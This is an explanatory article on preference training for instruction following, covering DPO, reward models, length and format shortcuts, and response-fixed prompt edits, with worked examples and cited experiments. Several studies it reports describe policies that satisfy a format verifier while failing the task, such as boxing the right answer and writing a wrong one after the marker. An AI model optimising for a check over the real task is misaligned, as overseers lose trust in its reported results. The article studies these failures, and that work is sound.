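# Training models to follow the stated requirements by changing the prompt and keeping the response fixed

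## Requirements, preference pairs and shortcuts

Developers first train language models to predict text and later train them to answer people usefully. Much of the later phase is preference training, in which a person or another model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt, and the model learns to produce responses more like the preferred one. A known weakness is that a model can often learn which responses are preferred from the responses alone, regardless of the prompt's requirements. One proposed remedy is to change a requirement in the prompt while keeping the response the same, so that the verdict on that response changes.

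Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue and wants the answer in under 50 words. Two candidate answers are both accurate and well written, but one has 40 words and the other has 120. The 40-word answer is better because the other breaks the limit. If the user instead asks for at least 100 words, the 120-word answer is better, even though neither answer has changed.

| | 40-word answer | 120-word answer |
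|---|---|---|
| "under 50 words" | satisfies the prompt | violates it |
| "at least 100 words" | violates the prompt | satisfies it |

### The basic terms

The specification is everything the prompt requires of the response, which here is an explanation, under 50 words long, of why the sky is blue. A constraint is one separately checkable requirement in the specification, such as the word limit. In *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) write the specification as a set of constraints $c_1, \dots, c_m$, with a check $V(y, c_i)$ that equals 1 if response $y$ satisfies $c_i$ and 0 otherwise. A response follows the instruction only if every check equals 1.

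A verifier is whatever checks that a response meets a requirement. A few lines of code can check a word limit. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) calls constraints that code can check "hard" and those that require judging meaning, such as style or coherence, "soft". Another language model usually checks the soft ones.

*LIFT* (Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues, 2026) defines instruction following as satisfying explicit constraints while still performing the task the response is for. It tested 17 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The best average score was 0.96 out of 1 when each constraint applied to one section of a document, but no model scored above 0.85 on either set of tasks when constraints applied to the whole response. A judge model graded some of the constraints and agreed only partly with human annotators (an F1 score of 0.73, where 1 is perfect), so these scores are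 somewhat noisy.

The policy is the language model that writes the responses. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which is used to train the policy. A preference pair records that one item was judged better than another.

The table above contains two kinds of preference pair. Each row is a same-prompt pair, two responses compared under one prompt, which is the usual form of preference data. Each column is a response-fixed pair, one response compared under two prompts, only one of which it satisfies. The lower prompt is an edited prompt, a copy of the upper one with only one constraint changed. The four cells together form a crossed set, in which each response satisfies only its own prompt. Not every edit produces a crossed set; if the new limit had been "under 150 words", the 40-word answer would have satisfied both prompts.

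### From comparisons to a training signal

People do not choose consistently, so preference training treats a choice as a matter of probability. The standard formula goes back to the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the two responses, $r(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$ under prompt $x$, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 2 points gives 0.88, and a lead of 8 gives 0.9997. Lambert (2026) points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that only the difference between the scores matters, so adding the same constant to every score does not change the probability. When both responses share a prompt,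 any part of the score that depends only on the prompt therefore cancels out.

To train a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number. They then train the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the data, where $y_w$ is the preferred response and $y_l$ the rejected one. In the classic method, reinforcement learning then trains the policy to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

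Direct preference optimization, or DPO, drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from a known result about the reinforcement learning step: the policy $\pi$ that best trades off reward against drift has a simple mathematical form. Solving that form for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

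The last term is awkward to compute, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, and both responses in a same-prompt pair share the prompt. Put the expression into the Bradley-Terry formula and $Z(x)$ disappears, which leaves the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{\text{pairs}} -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)$$

$$g_w = \log \pi_\theta(y_w\,|\,x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\,|\,x), \qquad g_l = \log \pi_\theta(y_l\,|\,x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\,|\,x)$$

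The loss is an average over the $N$ preference pairs. $g_w$ is the change in the preferred response's log probability since training began, and $g_l$ is the corresponding change for the rejected response. The policy, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, assigns probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to response $y$ given prompt $x$. The reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before this training. The positive number $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the policy close to the reference model. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) still uses DPO, with $\beta = 0.1$.

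At the start of training the policy and the reference are identical, so $g_w$ and $g_l$ are both zero and the loss on any pair is $\log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose the prompt requires an answer under 50 words, and training raises the log probability of a 40-word answer by 5 and lowers that of a 120-word answer by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the quantity inside the sigmoid becomes 1 and the loss drops to 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference $g_w - g_l$, and Lambert notes that in practice the probabilities of both responses often fall, the rejected one's by more.

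KTO (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) learns from a yes-or-no label on whether a single response is desirable for its prompt, so it needs no preference pairs. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which replaces the reward model with a verifier that rewards a response if it passes a check.

### A reward model that only counts words

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the right label in the training data but is not what makes the label right. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The experimenters intended the network to use shape, but position and the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller)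 predicted the labels equally well. The network used position. It did very well on new pictures laid out the same way, but no better than chance once the shapes moved.

Preference data can go wrong in the same way. A reward model that ignores the prompt and awards 0.1 points per word gives the 120-word answer 12 points and the 40-word answer 4. Suppose its training data consists of same-prompt pairs in which the longer answer always won, perhaps because every prompt asked for at least 100 words, or because no prompt set a limit and the annotators liked detail. The model ranks every pair correctly. For a pair with these two lengths, it gives the recorded choice a probability of 0.9997, for a loss of about 0.0003, and a larger award per word can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. New test pairs from the same source would not expose the problem either. But when a user asks for under 50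 words, the model still gives the 120-word answer a 0.9997 probability of being the better one.

Length is a response-only shortcut, meaning one that a model can use without reading the prompt. Lambert observes that average users often like longer, more complete answers, so a model that learns to favor length has learned something true about them. But the shortcut misleads the model when the prompt calls for a shorter answer.

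Real data are less lopsided than the invented set. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) draws on 3,200 pairs of human-written answers. The preferred answer was longer in 1,894 pairs and shorter in 1,083, and the lengths differed by fewer than ten words in the other 223. Always choosing the longer answer would pick the preferred one in 64% of the pairs with a clear difference in length, which is often enough for a model to learn the pattern. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that a reward based on length alone reproduced most of the gains from a learned reward model.

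The same 2024 paper makes the edit from the opening example, but only with upper limits, not minimums such as "write at least 100 words". Where the longer answer had won, the paper adds a word limit to the prompt that falls between the two answers' lengths, so the longer answer now loses.

### What it would mean to attend to the requirement

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) argued in *IOPO* that existing methods compare different responses to one instruction, which makes it hard for a model to pick up the instruction's fine detail. They added comparisons that keep the response fixed and vary the instruction. The word counter can do no better than chance on a response-fixed pair, because it gives the 40-word answer 4 points under either prompt.

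Ruling out one wrong rule does not guarantee that a model learns the right one. Suppose the response-fixed pairs contain only short answers. Then the prompt with "under" always wins and the prompt with "at least" always loses, so a model can get every pair right from the wording of the prompt without using the answer. This would be a prompt-only shortcut. The number of constraints in the prompt could be another, if the edits tended to add some. Changing the prompt and keeping the response fixed may therefore teach a model to use a different cue instead of the requirement itself.

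"Using" or "attending to" a requirement is ambiguous, and the research covers at least three senses of it.

One is about behaviour, and requires the output to change correctly when the constraint changes. A policy passes if it writes a short answer for "under 50 words" and a long one for "at least 100 words". A reward model passes if its ranking of the two fixed answers reverses. To be correct, an output has to do the task as well as satisfy the constraint. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, give the example of a tiramisu recipe that never uses the same word twice, where the task and the constraint conflict. Models they had trained on constraint checks tended to prioritize the constraint over the task. One such model got much better at satisfying constraints, but its score on AlpacaEval 2, a test of general helpfulness, fell from 33.5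 to 21.3.

Another sense is the literal one, the attention weights inside a language model. These numbers set how much each earlier token contributes as the model produces the next one, and researchers can measure how much of that weight falls on the words of a constraint. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured this in models answering directly and in the same models told to reason step by step first. Reasoning lowered the accuracy of 13 of the 14 models on IFEval, a common test of checkable constraints, and the models put less attention on the constraints while writing their answers. The team suggested that this drop in attention might explain part of the loss in accuracy.

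Raw attention is hard to interpret because a long constraint collects more of it just by having more tokens. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) corrects for this with a score. The score is the constraints' share of the smallest set of tokens that together hold half the attention, divided by their share of all the tokens in the context. If a constraint makes up 6 of 60 tokens but 3 of the 15 most attended, the score is 0.2 divided by 0.1, or 2, twice what chance would give. A high score is weak evidence of compliance, because a model can attend heavily to "under 50 words" and still miscount. A low score doesn't show that the model ignored the constraint, because earlier layers may already have copied the information to other positions.

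The most demanding sense is that the behaviour carries over to constraints absent from training. Pyatkin and colleagues built the IFBench benchmark to test this. IFEval uses 25 constraint templates, and many developers had trained on similar ones. IFBench adds 58 new constraints, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. One 8-billion-parameter model scored 81.1 on IFEval and 25.5 on IFBench. After reinforcement learning on IFEval's constraints and 29 others, none from IFBench, it scored 92.2 and 44.6. Some of the skill clearly transferred, but the IFBench score was still much lower. Transfer can be incomplete even within a single type of constraint. Models trained on one range of numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences, did worse on limits of 1 to 20 than models whose training included that range.

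## Evidence that models follow habits instead of the request

The reward model that only counted words was an invented example, but real models can fail in similar ways. A policy that has learned to answer in one format may keep using it when a user asks for another. A reward model may give a maths solution nearly the same score when the question is missing. The evidence on policies is fairly clear, but the evidence on reward models looks contradictory at first, because one study found that the prompt hardly matters and another found that it matters more than anything else.

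### One format in training, another in the request

When developers use reinforcement learning to improve a model's maths, the verifier has to find the final answer before it can check it. Developers therefore ask for the answer in a fixed format and reward only correct answers that appear in that format. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, tested whether this makes a policy worse at following a request for a different format. (RLVR is short for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.)

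They used two formats. One puts the final answer after four hash signs, as in "#### 42", and the other puts it inside `\boxed{}`, a typesetting command that draws a box around it.

The team started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters that could already follow both requests. They trained one copy on prompts with an instruction to use hash signs, and its verifier checked only the text after them. They trained another copy on prompts with an instruction to use a box, and its verifier checked only the text in the box. Both copies trained for 100 steps on the same 7,377 problems from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. The team trained five such pairs, changing only the random seeds between pairs.

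Each trained policy then answered 1,319 new problems under both requests. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained an answer in the requested format. A response counted even if its answer was wrong or it also used the other format, so the figures measure only compliance with the format.

| | Trained on box, asked for hash signs | Trained on box, asked for box | Trained on hash signs, asked for hash signs | Trained on hash signs, asked for box |
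|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 95.45 | 99.77 | 95.45 | 99.77 |
| Seed 83 | 60.12 | 99.85 | 99.70 | 99.62 |
| Seed 84 | 25.63 | 99.85 | 99.85 | 99.77 |
| Seed 85 | 97.95 | 99.77 | 99.70 | 99.55 |
| Seed 86 | 59.51 | 99.85 | 99.92 | 99.62 |
| Seed 87 | 21.08 | 99.77 | 99.92 | 99.92 |

Training on the box lowered compliance with the hash request by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of the five runs and raised it by 2.5 points in the other. In the four runs that got worse, nearly every response that lacked the hash signs had a box instead, including 1,038 of the 1,041 failures with seed 87. The starting model made that mistake on only 31 problems.

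The wording of the request does not explain the result. On 300 of the problems, the team also tried two rewordings, such as "Give the final answer after '####'." Compliance fell by an average of 42 points under the original wording and by 34 and 41 points under the new ones. Under all three wordings, the same four runs got worse and seed 85 improved.

The likely explanation is that training gave no extra reward for following the request. Every prompt in the box group asked for a box, so a policy that always used a box earned as much reward as one that used the requested format. Which of these policies a run learned seems to have been a matter of chance, since the runs differed only in their seeds.

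Only training on the box did this harm. Policies trained on hash signs still used a box at least 99.55% of the time when asked to. The starting model already favored the box, so training on the box may have strengthened that tendency, while training on hash signs worked against it. Chang and colleagues also think familiarity matters, partly because of experiments with smaller models.

The problem does not always appear. The team ran a similar experiment on OLMo-2, another open model, with JSON and XML, two standard data formats. Before training, the model complied with 97.4% of JSON requests and 98.4% of XML requests. Training on either format did not reduce compliance with the other in any of three seeds. Qwen's compliance had also been high before training, so a high starting rate is not enough to prevent the problem. Both the model and the formats differed from those in the Qwen experiment,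 so the results cannot separate their effects.

### What an ordinary test would miss

A test that used the training format would have found nothing wrong. Every policy trained on the box used it at least 99.77% of the time when asked for it. To capture what such a test misses, Chang and colleagues combined all four conditions into one number:

$$I = (P_{H,h} - P_{B,h}) - (P_{H,b} - P_{B,b})$$

$P$ is the percentage of responses that comply. The capital letter gives the training format ($H$ for hash signs, $B$ for box), and the lowercase letter gives the requested one. $I$ is the hash-trained policy's lead over the box-trained policy under the hash request, minus its lead under the box request. If both policies followed both requests equally well, $I$ would be zero. It was 78.7 points with seed 87 and averaged 47.1 over the five seeds.

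The same calculation for accuracy gave an average of 42.7 points with a strict grader, which accepted a correct answer only in the requested format. With a lenient grader, which looked for the answer anywhere in the response, the average was −0.2. So the box-trained policies still solved about as many problems, but often gave the answer in the wrong format. A program that looks for the answer after four hash signs would not find it, though this may not matter to a person reading the solution.

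The choice of grader can also make training look far more useful than it was. After training on hash signs, a smaller Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters rose from 11% to 75% on GSM8K under the strict grader. When Chang and colleagues had human annotators judge the final answer in a sample of the responses, the model had improved by only 2 to 5 points. The sample was small enough that the true change could have been negative, but the strict grader overstated the gain by at least 34 points, so most of what the model had learned was where to put the answer.

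### Changing only the final marker

In reinforcement learning, a policy trains on its own responses, so the two groups trained on different text as well as different formats. Chang and colleagues removed the difference in text by using supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to reproduce example responses.

The team made two copies of 7,377 worked solutions that differed only in the marker around the final answer, which was hash signs in one copy and a box in the other. The training prompts contained only the maths question and did not mention a format. The team then trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on each copy and tested it on 500 new problems, with four responses to each.

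| First seed | Correct, in the requested format | Correct anywhere in the response |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on hash signs, asked for hash signs | 53.8% | 53.9% |
| Trained on hash signs, asked for a box | 0.0% | 56.2% |
| Trained on a box, asked for hash signs | 0.1% | 56.2% |
| Trained on a box, asked for a box | 55.6% | 55.6% |

The models solved roughly the same number of problems under either request, but almost never gave a correct answer in a format they had not trained on. Two more seeds gave nearly identical results.

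The group trained on hash signs provides the stronger evidence. Before training, the model scored 55.9 points higher under the box request than under the hash request, so its score under the box request must have been at least 55.9%. A different marker at the end of each training example was enough to reduce that score to zero. Both groups also became worse at maths, falling from about 70% to 55% on the lenient measure. The training was therefore rather damaging in general, and gentler training might have preserved more of the old behaviour.

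The interaction $I$ also depends on the reward. In one run with SmolLM2, a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the team compared a reward that required the format with one that accepted a correct answer in any format. $I$ was 64.1 points with the requirement and −6.5 without it. SmolLM2 initially followed fewer than a third of either kind of request, so this run mostly shows how a format habit forms and is weaker evidence of how a model loses an ability it had.

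### The right format with the wrong answer

The policies trained on hash signs followed both requests in the main experiment, so they seem to be its success. But they showed a different fault when Chang and colleagues tested them on MATH500, a set of 500 harder, competition-style problems whose answers include fractions, negative numbers and algebraic expressions.

With seed 83, the trained policy gave an answer after hash signs in 99.4% of its responses, up from 63.4% before training. But the share of problems with a correct answer after the hash signs fell slightly, from 53.0% to 51.8%. In 67 responses, the policy put the correct answer in a box and then wrote a wrong one after the hash signs. In one, it boxed −50 and ended with "#### 50". In another, it boxed the complex number 6+9i and ended with "#### 69".

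GSM8K answers are nearly always plain whole numbers, and the trained policy had apparently learned that digits follow hash signs. For 180 of the MATH500 problems, the correct answer was not zero or a positive whole number. The trained policy still wrote only digits after the hash signs in 159 of them, compared with 3 for the starting model. The number of correct answers after the hash signs fell from 87 to 13.

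The result varied with the seed. Two other policies trained on hash signs gained 11 and 16 points in the requested format. But the lenient score fell in all three runs, by 7 to 11 points.

A verifier that checked only for the marker would have passed all 67 contradictory responses. The policy followed the format constraint but failed the task the format was meant for, much like the models that Pyatkin and colleagues trained on constraint checks.

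These experiments cover small open models and a single kind of constraint. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark that Chang and colleagues cite, tests more broadly whether models can set aside their training conventions when an instruction conflicts with them. *LIFT* found that much stronger models still break constraints, but its scores do not show whether habits from training are the cause.

### Planted cues under three training methods

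Even if habits come from the training data, a different training method might make models less likely to learn them. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT, DPO and KTO on data planted with misleading cues.

Some of the cues were features of the preferred response unrelated to its quality. When the task was to answer questions about a document, for instance, the preferred answer always included a date and the rejected one never did. In an instruction-following task, each sentence of the preferred response ended with a special word such as "Amen". Other datasets were misleading because they were too narrow, including one in which every correct answer to a maths problem was between 1 and 5.

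Each cue affected either 10% or 90% of the training data. The team trained 162 models, one for each combination of three Llama model sizes, nine datasets, three methods and these two proportions. They then tested the models on broader data, where the cue was no longer reliable.

No training method was best on every task. SFT often scored between 0.40 and 0.48 on most of the document questions, compared with 0.30 to 0.34 for DPO and KTO, but it did worse than both on maths. Raising the proportion of misleading data from 10% to 90% often lowered accuracy, though in several maths settings it stayed level or rose slightly.

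The comparison tests resistance to shortcuts less well than it appears to. DPO and KTO were already ahead on maths when only 10% of the data carried the cue, so they may suit that task better. The instruction-following results would be the most relevant here, but on two of the three datasets, scores were so low in nearly every condition that they had little room to fall. On the third, where correct responses used a vocabulary of only three words, most models got worse as more of the data carried the cue.

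The study makes it doubtful that switching to DPO will solve the problem. When only the preferred responses contain dates, the date is a response-only shortcut, and DPO can't correct for it unless other pairs in the data show that the date is irrelevant.

### Reward models without the question

A policy that learns from a reward model can also pick up that model's blind spots. Earlier work on text classifiers had shown that a model can label a two-part input correctly from one part alone. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality*, looked for similar behaviour in reward models that judge step-by-step maths solutions.

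They sampled 32 solutions to each question and scored them. Then they altered the input, scored the solutions again and measured how much each score changed. In some tests they deleted the question, half of the solution's steps, or everything except the final answer. In others they paired the solution with a different question or replaced the numbers in the original question with random ones.

Deleting the question generally changed the scores least, and deleting all the steps changed them most. Xu and colleagues concluded that reward models score a solution mainly on whether it is coherent and make little use of the question.

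They also tested whether the altered scores still helped in choosing between solutions. A policy generated several solutions to each problem, and the reward model picked the one with the highest score. The table gives average accuracy on four maths benchmarks for two of the combinations they tried.

| What the reward model saw | Qwen policy (7B), Skywork reward model (1.5B), best of 16 | Llama policy (1B), Llama reward model (8B), best of 8 |
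|---|---|---|
| No reward model, one solution | 64.4 | 24.8 |
| Question and full solution | 66.5 | 35.2 |
| Question deleted | 66.1 | 32.2 |
| First half of the steps deleted | 65.5 | 32.2 |
| Second half of the steps deleted | 64.6 | 32.6 |
| A different question | 65.4 | 24.0 |

The Skywork column supports their conclusion. Choosing with the full input added 2.1 points, and deleting the question reduced that gain by only 0.4 points. The Llama column supports it less. Choosing with the full input added 10.4 points, and deleting the question reduced that gain by 3.0 points, about as much as deleting half of the solution did.

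The bottom row is evidence against the idea that the question matters little. A reward model that ignored the question would have picked the same solution whichever question it was given. But with the wrong question, the Llama reward model did slightly worse than no selection, and the Skywork model lost about half its benefit.

A maths solution usually repeats the important facts from the question, which probably explains the difference. The reward model can recover much of a deleted question from the solution, whereas a wrong question contradicts the solution. Deleting the question is therefore a poor test of whether a reward model uses it. Mao and colleagues (2025) tried to measure more directly how much of a reward does not depend on the prompt.

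### Reward models with the wrong prompt

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026), a study of how well reward models compare responses to different prompts, found the opposite. Its main tests used six general-purpose reward models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The data included HelpSteer2, a collection of human-rated responses to everyday requests.

The two researchers scored each response under its own prompt and under four random prompts from the rest of the collection. A random prompt lowered the score by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations, depending on the reward model. Responses scored highest under their own prompt in 88% to 99% of cases, compared with 20% by chance. Rewording the original prompt moved scores by only 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average.

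They then fitted a statistical model that separated how much the score depended on the response, on the prompt, and on whether the response belonged to that prompt. The last effect was the largest, at 4 to 18 times the effect of the response.

Modrzejewski and Radzikowski also tested whether the original prompts get higher scores whatever the response. When they replaced every response with the same generic reply, the original prompt won about 20% of the time, which is the chance rate.

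The size of the effect depends on technical details. Removing the end-of-response marker cut one reward model's penalty for a random prompt from 3.16 standard deviations to 0.51. The reward models may detect mismatches well only when the input looks the way it did in training.

### Can both findings be right?

Much of the apparent conflict between the two studies comes from comparing a missing prompt with a wrong one. In both studies, a wrong prompt changed scores considerably, but the main result from Xu and colleagues is about a missing prompt.

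*Poolwise* also comes close to deleting the prompt by replacing every prompt with one fixed instruction, such as "Please respond." On HelpSteer, an earlier collection of rated responses, the researchers measured how closely the reward models' scores followed human ratings among responses to the same prompt. With the real prompt, a rise of one standard deviation in the human rating went with a rise of 0.34 to 0.54 standard deviations in the score. With the fixed instruction, the figure dropped to between −0.19 and 0.21. Without the real prompt, these models lost most of their ability to tell better responses from worse ones.

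The missing prompt mattered much more for everyday requests than for maths. This may be because a reader can usually work out a maths problem from its solution, but cannot tell from a friendly 200-word email that the user wanted 50 words. The reward models also differed. Those in the maths study estimate whether a solution is correct, while the *Poolwise* models learned from preferences or ratings of general responses. Neither study ran its reward models on the other's task, so the kind of model could explain part of the gap.

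Another possible explanation is that a wrong topic is easier to notice than one changed constraint. *Poolwise* offers some support, because the penalty shrank as the substitute prompt came closer to the original:

| Substitute prompt | Drop in score, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Random, unrelated | 1.1 to 3.7 |
| A related task | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Only part of the original question | 0.7 to 1.3 |
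| The original question and more | 0.7 to 1.2 |

But a smaller penalty is often appropriate. A response that answers a whole question also answers any part of it, so it deserves a better score than a response on another subject. And when the substitute prompt asked for more than the original, the reward models still scored the response higher with the original prompt in 90% to 95% of cases, so they did penalize missing content.

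Scores on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, are better evidence that exact constraints are difficult. The six models scored between 0.30 and 0.49 on its test of precise instruction following, and this was each model's lowest score among the five categories that *Poolwise* lists. They scored between 0.51 and 0.97 on the test of whether a response stays on topic.

One result from the maths study, however, suggests that small edits aren't always harder to notice. Replacing the numbers in a question keeps the topic the same, yet it changed scores more than swapping in a completely different question, especially on GSM8K.

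Perhaps a reward model's reaction to an edit depends on how easily it can detect the conflict, not on how large the edit is. If a question and its solution both mention 16 eggs, changing the question to 23 makes the two texts visibly disagree. But if the prompt sets a limit of 50 words, a 60-word answer need not contain anything that contradicts the words "under 50", so the reward model has to count. That would explain why these models react strongly to a changed number in a maths problem but do poorly on precise instructions.

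Neither study tested this explanation. A test would need response-fixed pairs whose prompts differ in a single constraint, such as a word limit.

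## What each kind of comparison can teach

A same-prompt pair and a response-fixed pair expose different mistakes, and simple algebra shows which kind of pair exposes which mistakes. The algebra applies to any score $r(x,y)$ of a response $y$ under a prompt $x$, whether the score comes from a reward model or from the formula that DPO uses in place of one.

### Splitting a score into three parts

Any such score is a sum of three parts:

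$$r(x,y) = a(x) + b(y) + m(x,y)$$

The prompt part, $a(x)$, depends only on the prompt, and the response part, $b(y)$, depends only on the response. The match part, $m(x,y)$, is the remainder, which depends on the combination of the two. A model that only counts words has only a response part, and a model that always scores prompts containing "under" higher has only a prompt part. Only the match part can make the 40-word answer rank ahead under one prompt and behind under another.

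So far the split is not unique. Adding 5 to $b$ for long answers and subtracting 5 from $m$ for the same answers leaves every score unchanged. Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) discuss this problem for statistical models in general in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. They solve it by requiring $m$ to average zero over the responses to each prompt and over the prompts for each response. Anything that could go into $a$ or $b$ then has to go there. If $b$ also averages zero, the split is unique.

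These averages depend on how common each prompt and response is, so the same scores can split differently on another dataset. But the differences between scores stay the same, and preference training uses only those.

*Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar split into a "prompt-free" and a "prompt-related" part. It averages the probabilities of preferring each response instead of the raw scores, because a few extreme scores can dominate a raw average. Suppose one response scores 1,000,000 on 0.1% of prompts and 0 on the rest, while another scores 0 on that 0.1% and 1 on the rest. The first averages 1,000 and the second 0.999, yet the second wins on 99.9% of prompts. For two equally common prompts, as in the example below, averaging scores and averaging probabilities give the same gap between the responses.

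### A worked example

Suppose a reward model gives these scores to the two answers about the blue sky:

| | 40-word answer | 120-word answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| "under 50 words" | 1 | 2 | 1.5 |
| "at least 100 words" | −1 | 4 | 1.5 |
| Average | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |

The two prompts have the same average, so neither has an advantage. The long answer averages 3 points more than the short one, a length bonus of 3. The match part is +1 where the answer satisfies the prompt and −1 where it doesn't. For example, the long answer under the short limit scores 2, which is the overall average of 1.5, plus 1.5 for being long, minus 1 for breaking the limit.

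The model ranks both response-fixed pairs (the columns) correctly by 2 points. The short answer scores 1 under the prompt it satisfies and −1 under the other, and the long answer scores 4 and 2. But under the prompt "under 50 words", the model scores the long answer 1 point above the short one. People mostly use reward models to choose between responses to one prompt, so perfect accuracy on response-fixed pairs can hide the most important failure.

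### What each comparison cancels

Three numbers describe any crossed set like this one. $A$ is the advantage of the "under 50 words" prompt, regardless of the response. $B$ is the bonus for the long answer, regardless of the prompt. With all four cells weighted equally, the averaging rule forces the match part to be $+M$ in the two matching cells and $-M$ in the other two. In the example, $A = 0$, $B = 3$ and $M = 1$.

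| Comparison | Lead of the correct option | In the example | What cancels | Shortcut that can win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same prompt, "under 50 words" | $2M - B$ | −1 | prompt part | response-only |
| Same prompt, "at least 100 words" | $2M + B$ | 5 | prompt part | response-only |
| 40-word answer, both prompts | $2M + A$ | 2 | response part | prompt-only |
| 120-word answer, both prompts | $2M - A$ | 2 | response part | prompt-only |
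| Double difference | $4M$ | 4 | both | neither |

The double difference adds the scores of the two matching cells and subtracts those of the two mismatched ones, which gives $(1 + 4) - (2 - 1) = 4$. This cancels everything except the match part. Zhang and colleagues train on this comparison in IOPO.

A same-prompt pair cancels $A$, so a large enough $B$ can decide it. Mao and colleagues explain that this rarely shows up in ordinary data because there are so many possible responses that the same two almost never appear together under a second prompt, so nothing in the data contradicts a score that ignores the prompt. They tested this on a dataset where the longer response won 80% of the pairs. The gap that came from the responses alone grew much faster for pairs in which the longer response won, and it shrank for the others. A model that sees only which response is longer does best by giving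 the longer one a bonus of $B = \log(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4.

A response-fixed pair cancels $B$ but not $A$. This can cause errors in a reward model trained only on same-prompt pairs, because that training does not determine $A$. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski show that adding any quantity $c(x)$ to all the scores for a prompt shifts a comparison between prompts $x$ and $x'$ by $c(x) - c(x')$. (DPO's normalizing term is one such quantity.) If $A$ were 3 in the example, the model would rank the 120-word answer's two prompts in the wrong order.

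Real reward models give some prompts much higher scores than others. On HelpSteer2, 34% to 64% of the variance in scores from Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's six main models lay between prompts, compared with essentially none in the human ratings. The prompt part of the score cannot account for all of this variance, because responses to the same prompt also resemble each other. When they replaced every prompt with one fixed instruction, much of the clustering by original prompt remained.

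The part of a score that comes from the prompt can be useful, because some prompts have better answers in the pool than others. When the researchers removed an estimate of each prompt's average score and then selected the best 30% of responses across many prompts, all six models chose less helpful responses, by 0.07 to 0.33 points on a scale from 0 to 4. In response-fixed training, the narrower mistake to avoid is favoring one version of a prompt over its edited copy when neither deserves an advantage.

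When a comparison changes both the prompt and the response, a model can learn to choose by looking at only one of them. Even so, in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), reward models trained on randomly matched prompt-response pairs did better than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The benefit was large when the responses to each prompt were too similar to be informative, and it faded as they became more varied. Within a crossed set, however, two combinations that differ in both prompt and response are either both correct or both incorrect, so there is no preference to learn.

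### Why canceling a bias does not remove it

Response-fixed pairs cannot correct the length bonus of 3 because it is the same on both sides of each pair. The derivation below shows this from the losses; it is not an experimental result.

Let $\ell(z) = -\log \sigma(z)$ be the loss on a pair whose correct option leads by $z$ points. The two response-fixed pairs have a total loss of

$$\ell(2M + A) + \ell(2M - A)$$

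$B$ does not appear, so the example's total of 0.25 would be the same with a length bonus of 0 or 300. Training on these pairs doesn't reward a length bonus, but it doesn't penalize an existing one either. The double difference has the same limitation, because its loss, $\ell(4M)$, does not contain $B$.

The two same-prompt pairs, which have opposite labels, have a total loss of

$$\ell(2M - B) + \ell(2M + B)$$

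The slope of this loss with respect to $B$ is

$$\sigma(B - 2M) - \sigma(-B - 2M)$$

The slope has the same sign as $B$, so lowering the loss pushes the bonus towards zero. In the example, the slope is $0.73 - 0.01 = 0.72$ and the total loss is 1.32. Removing the bonus while keeping $M = 1$ would reduce the loss to 0.25.

Both pairs are necessary. Training only on the "at least 100 words" pair would keep increasing the bonus for length, and training only on the "under 50 words" pair would eventually create a bonus for brevity.

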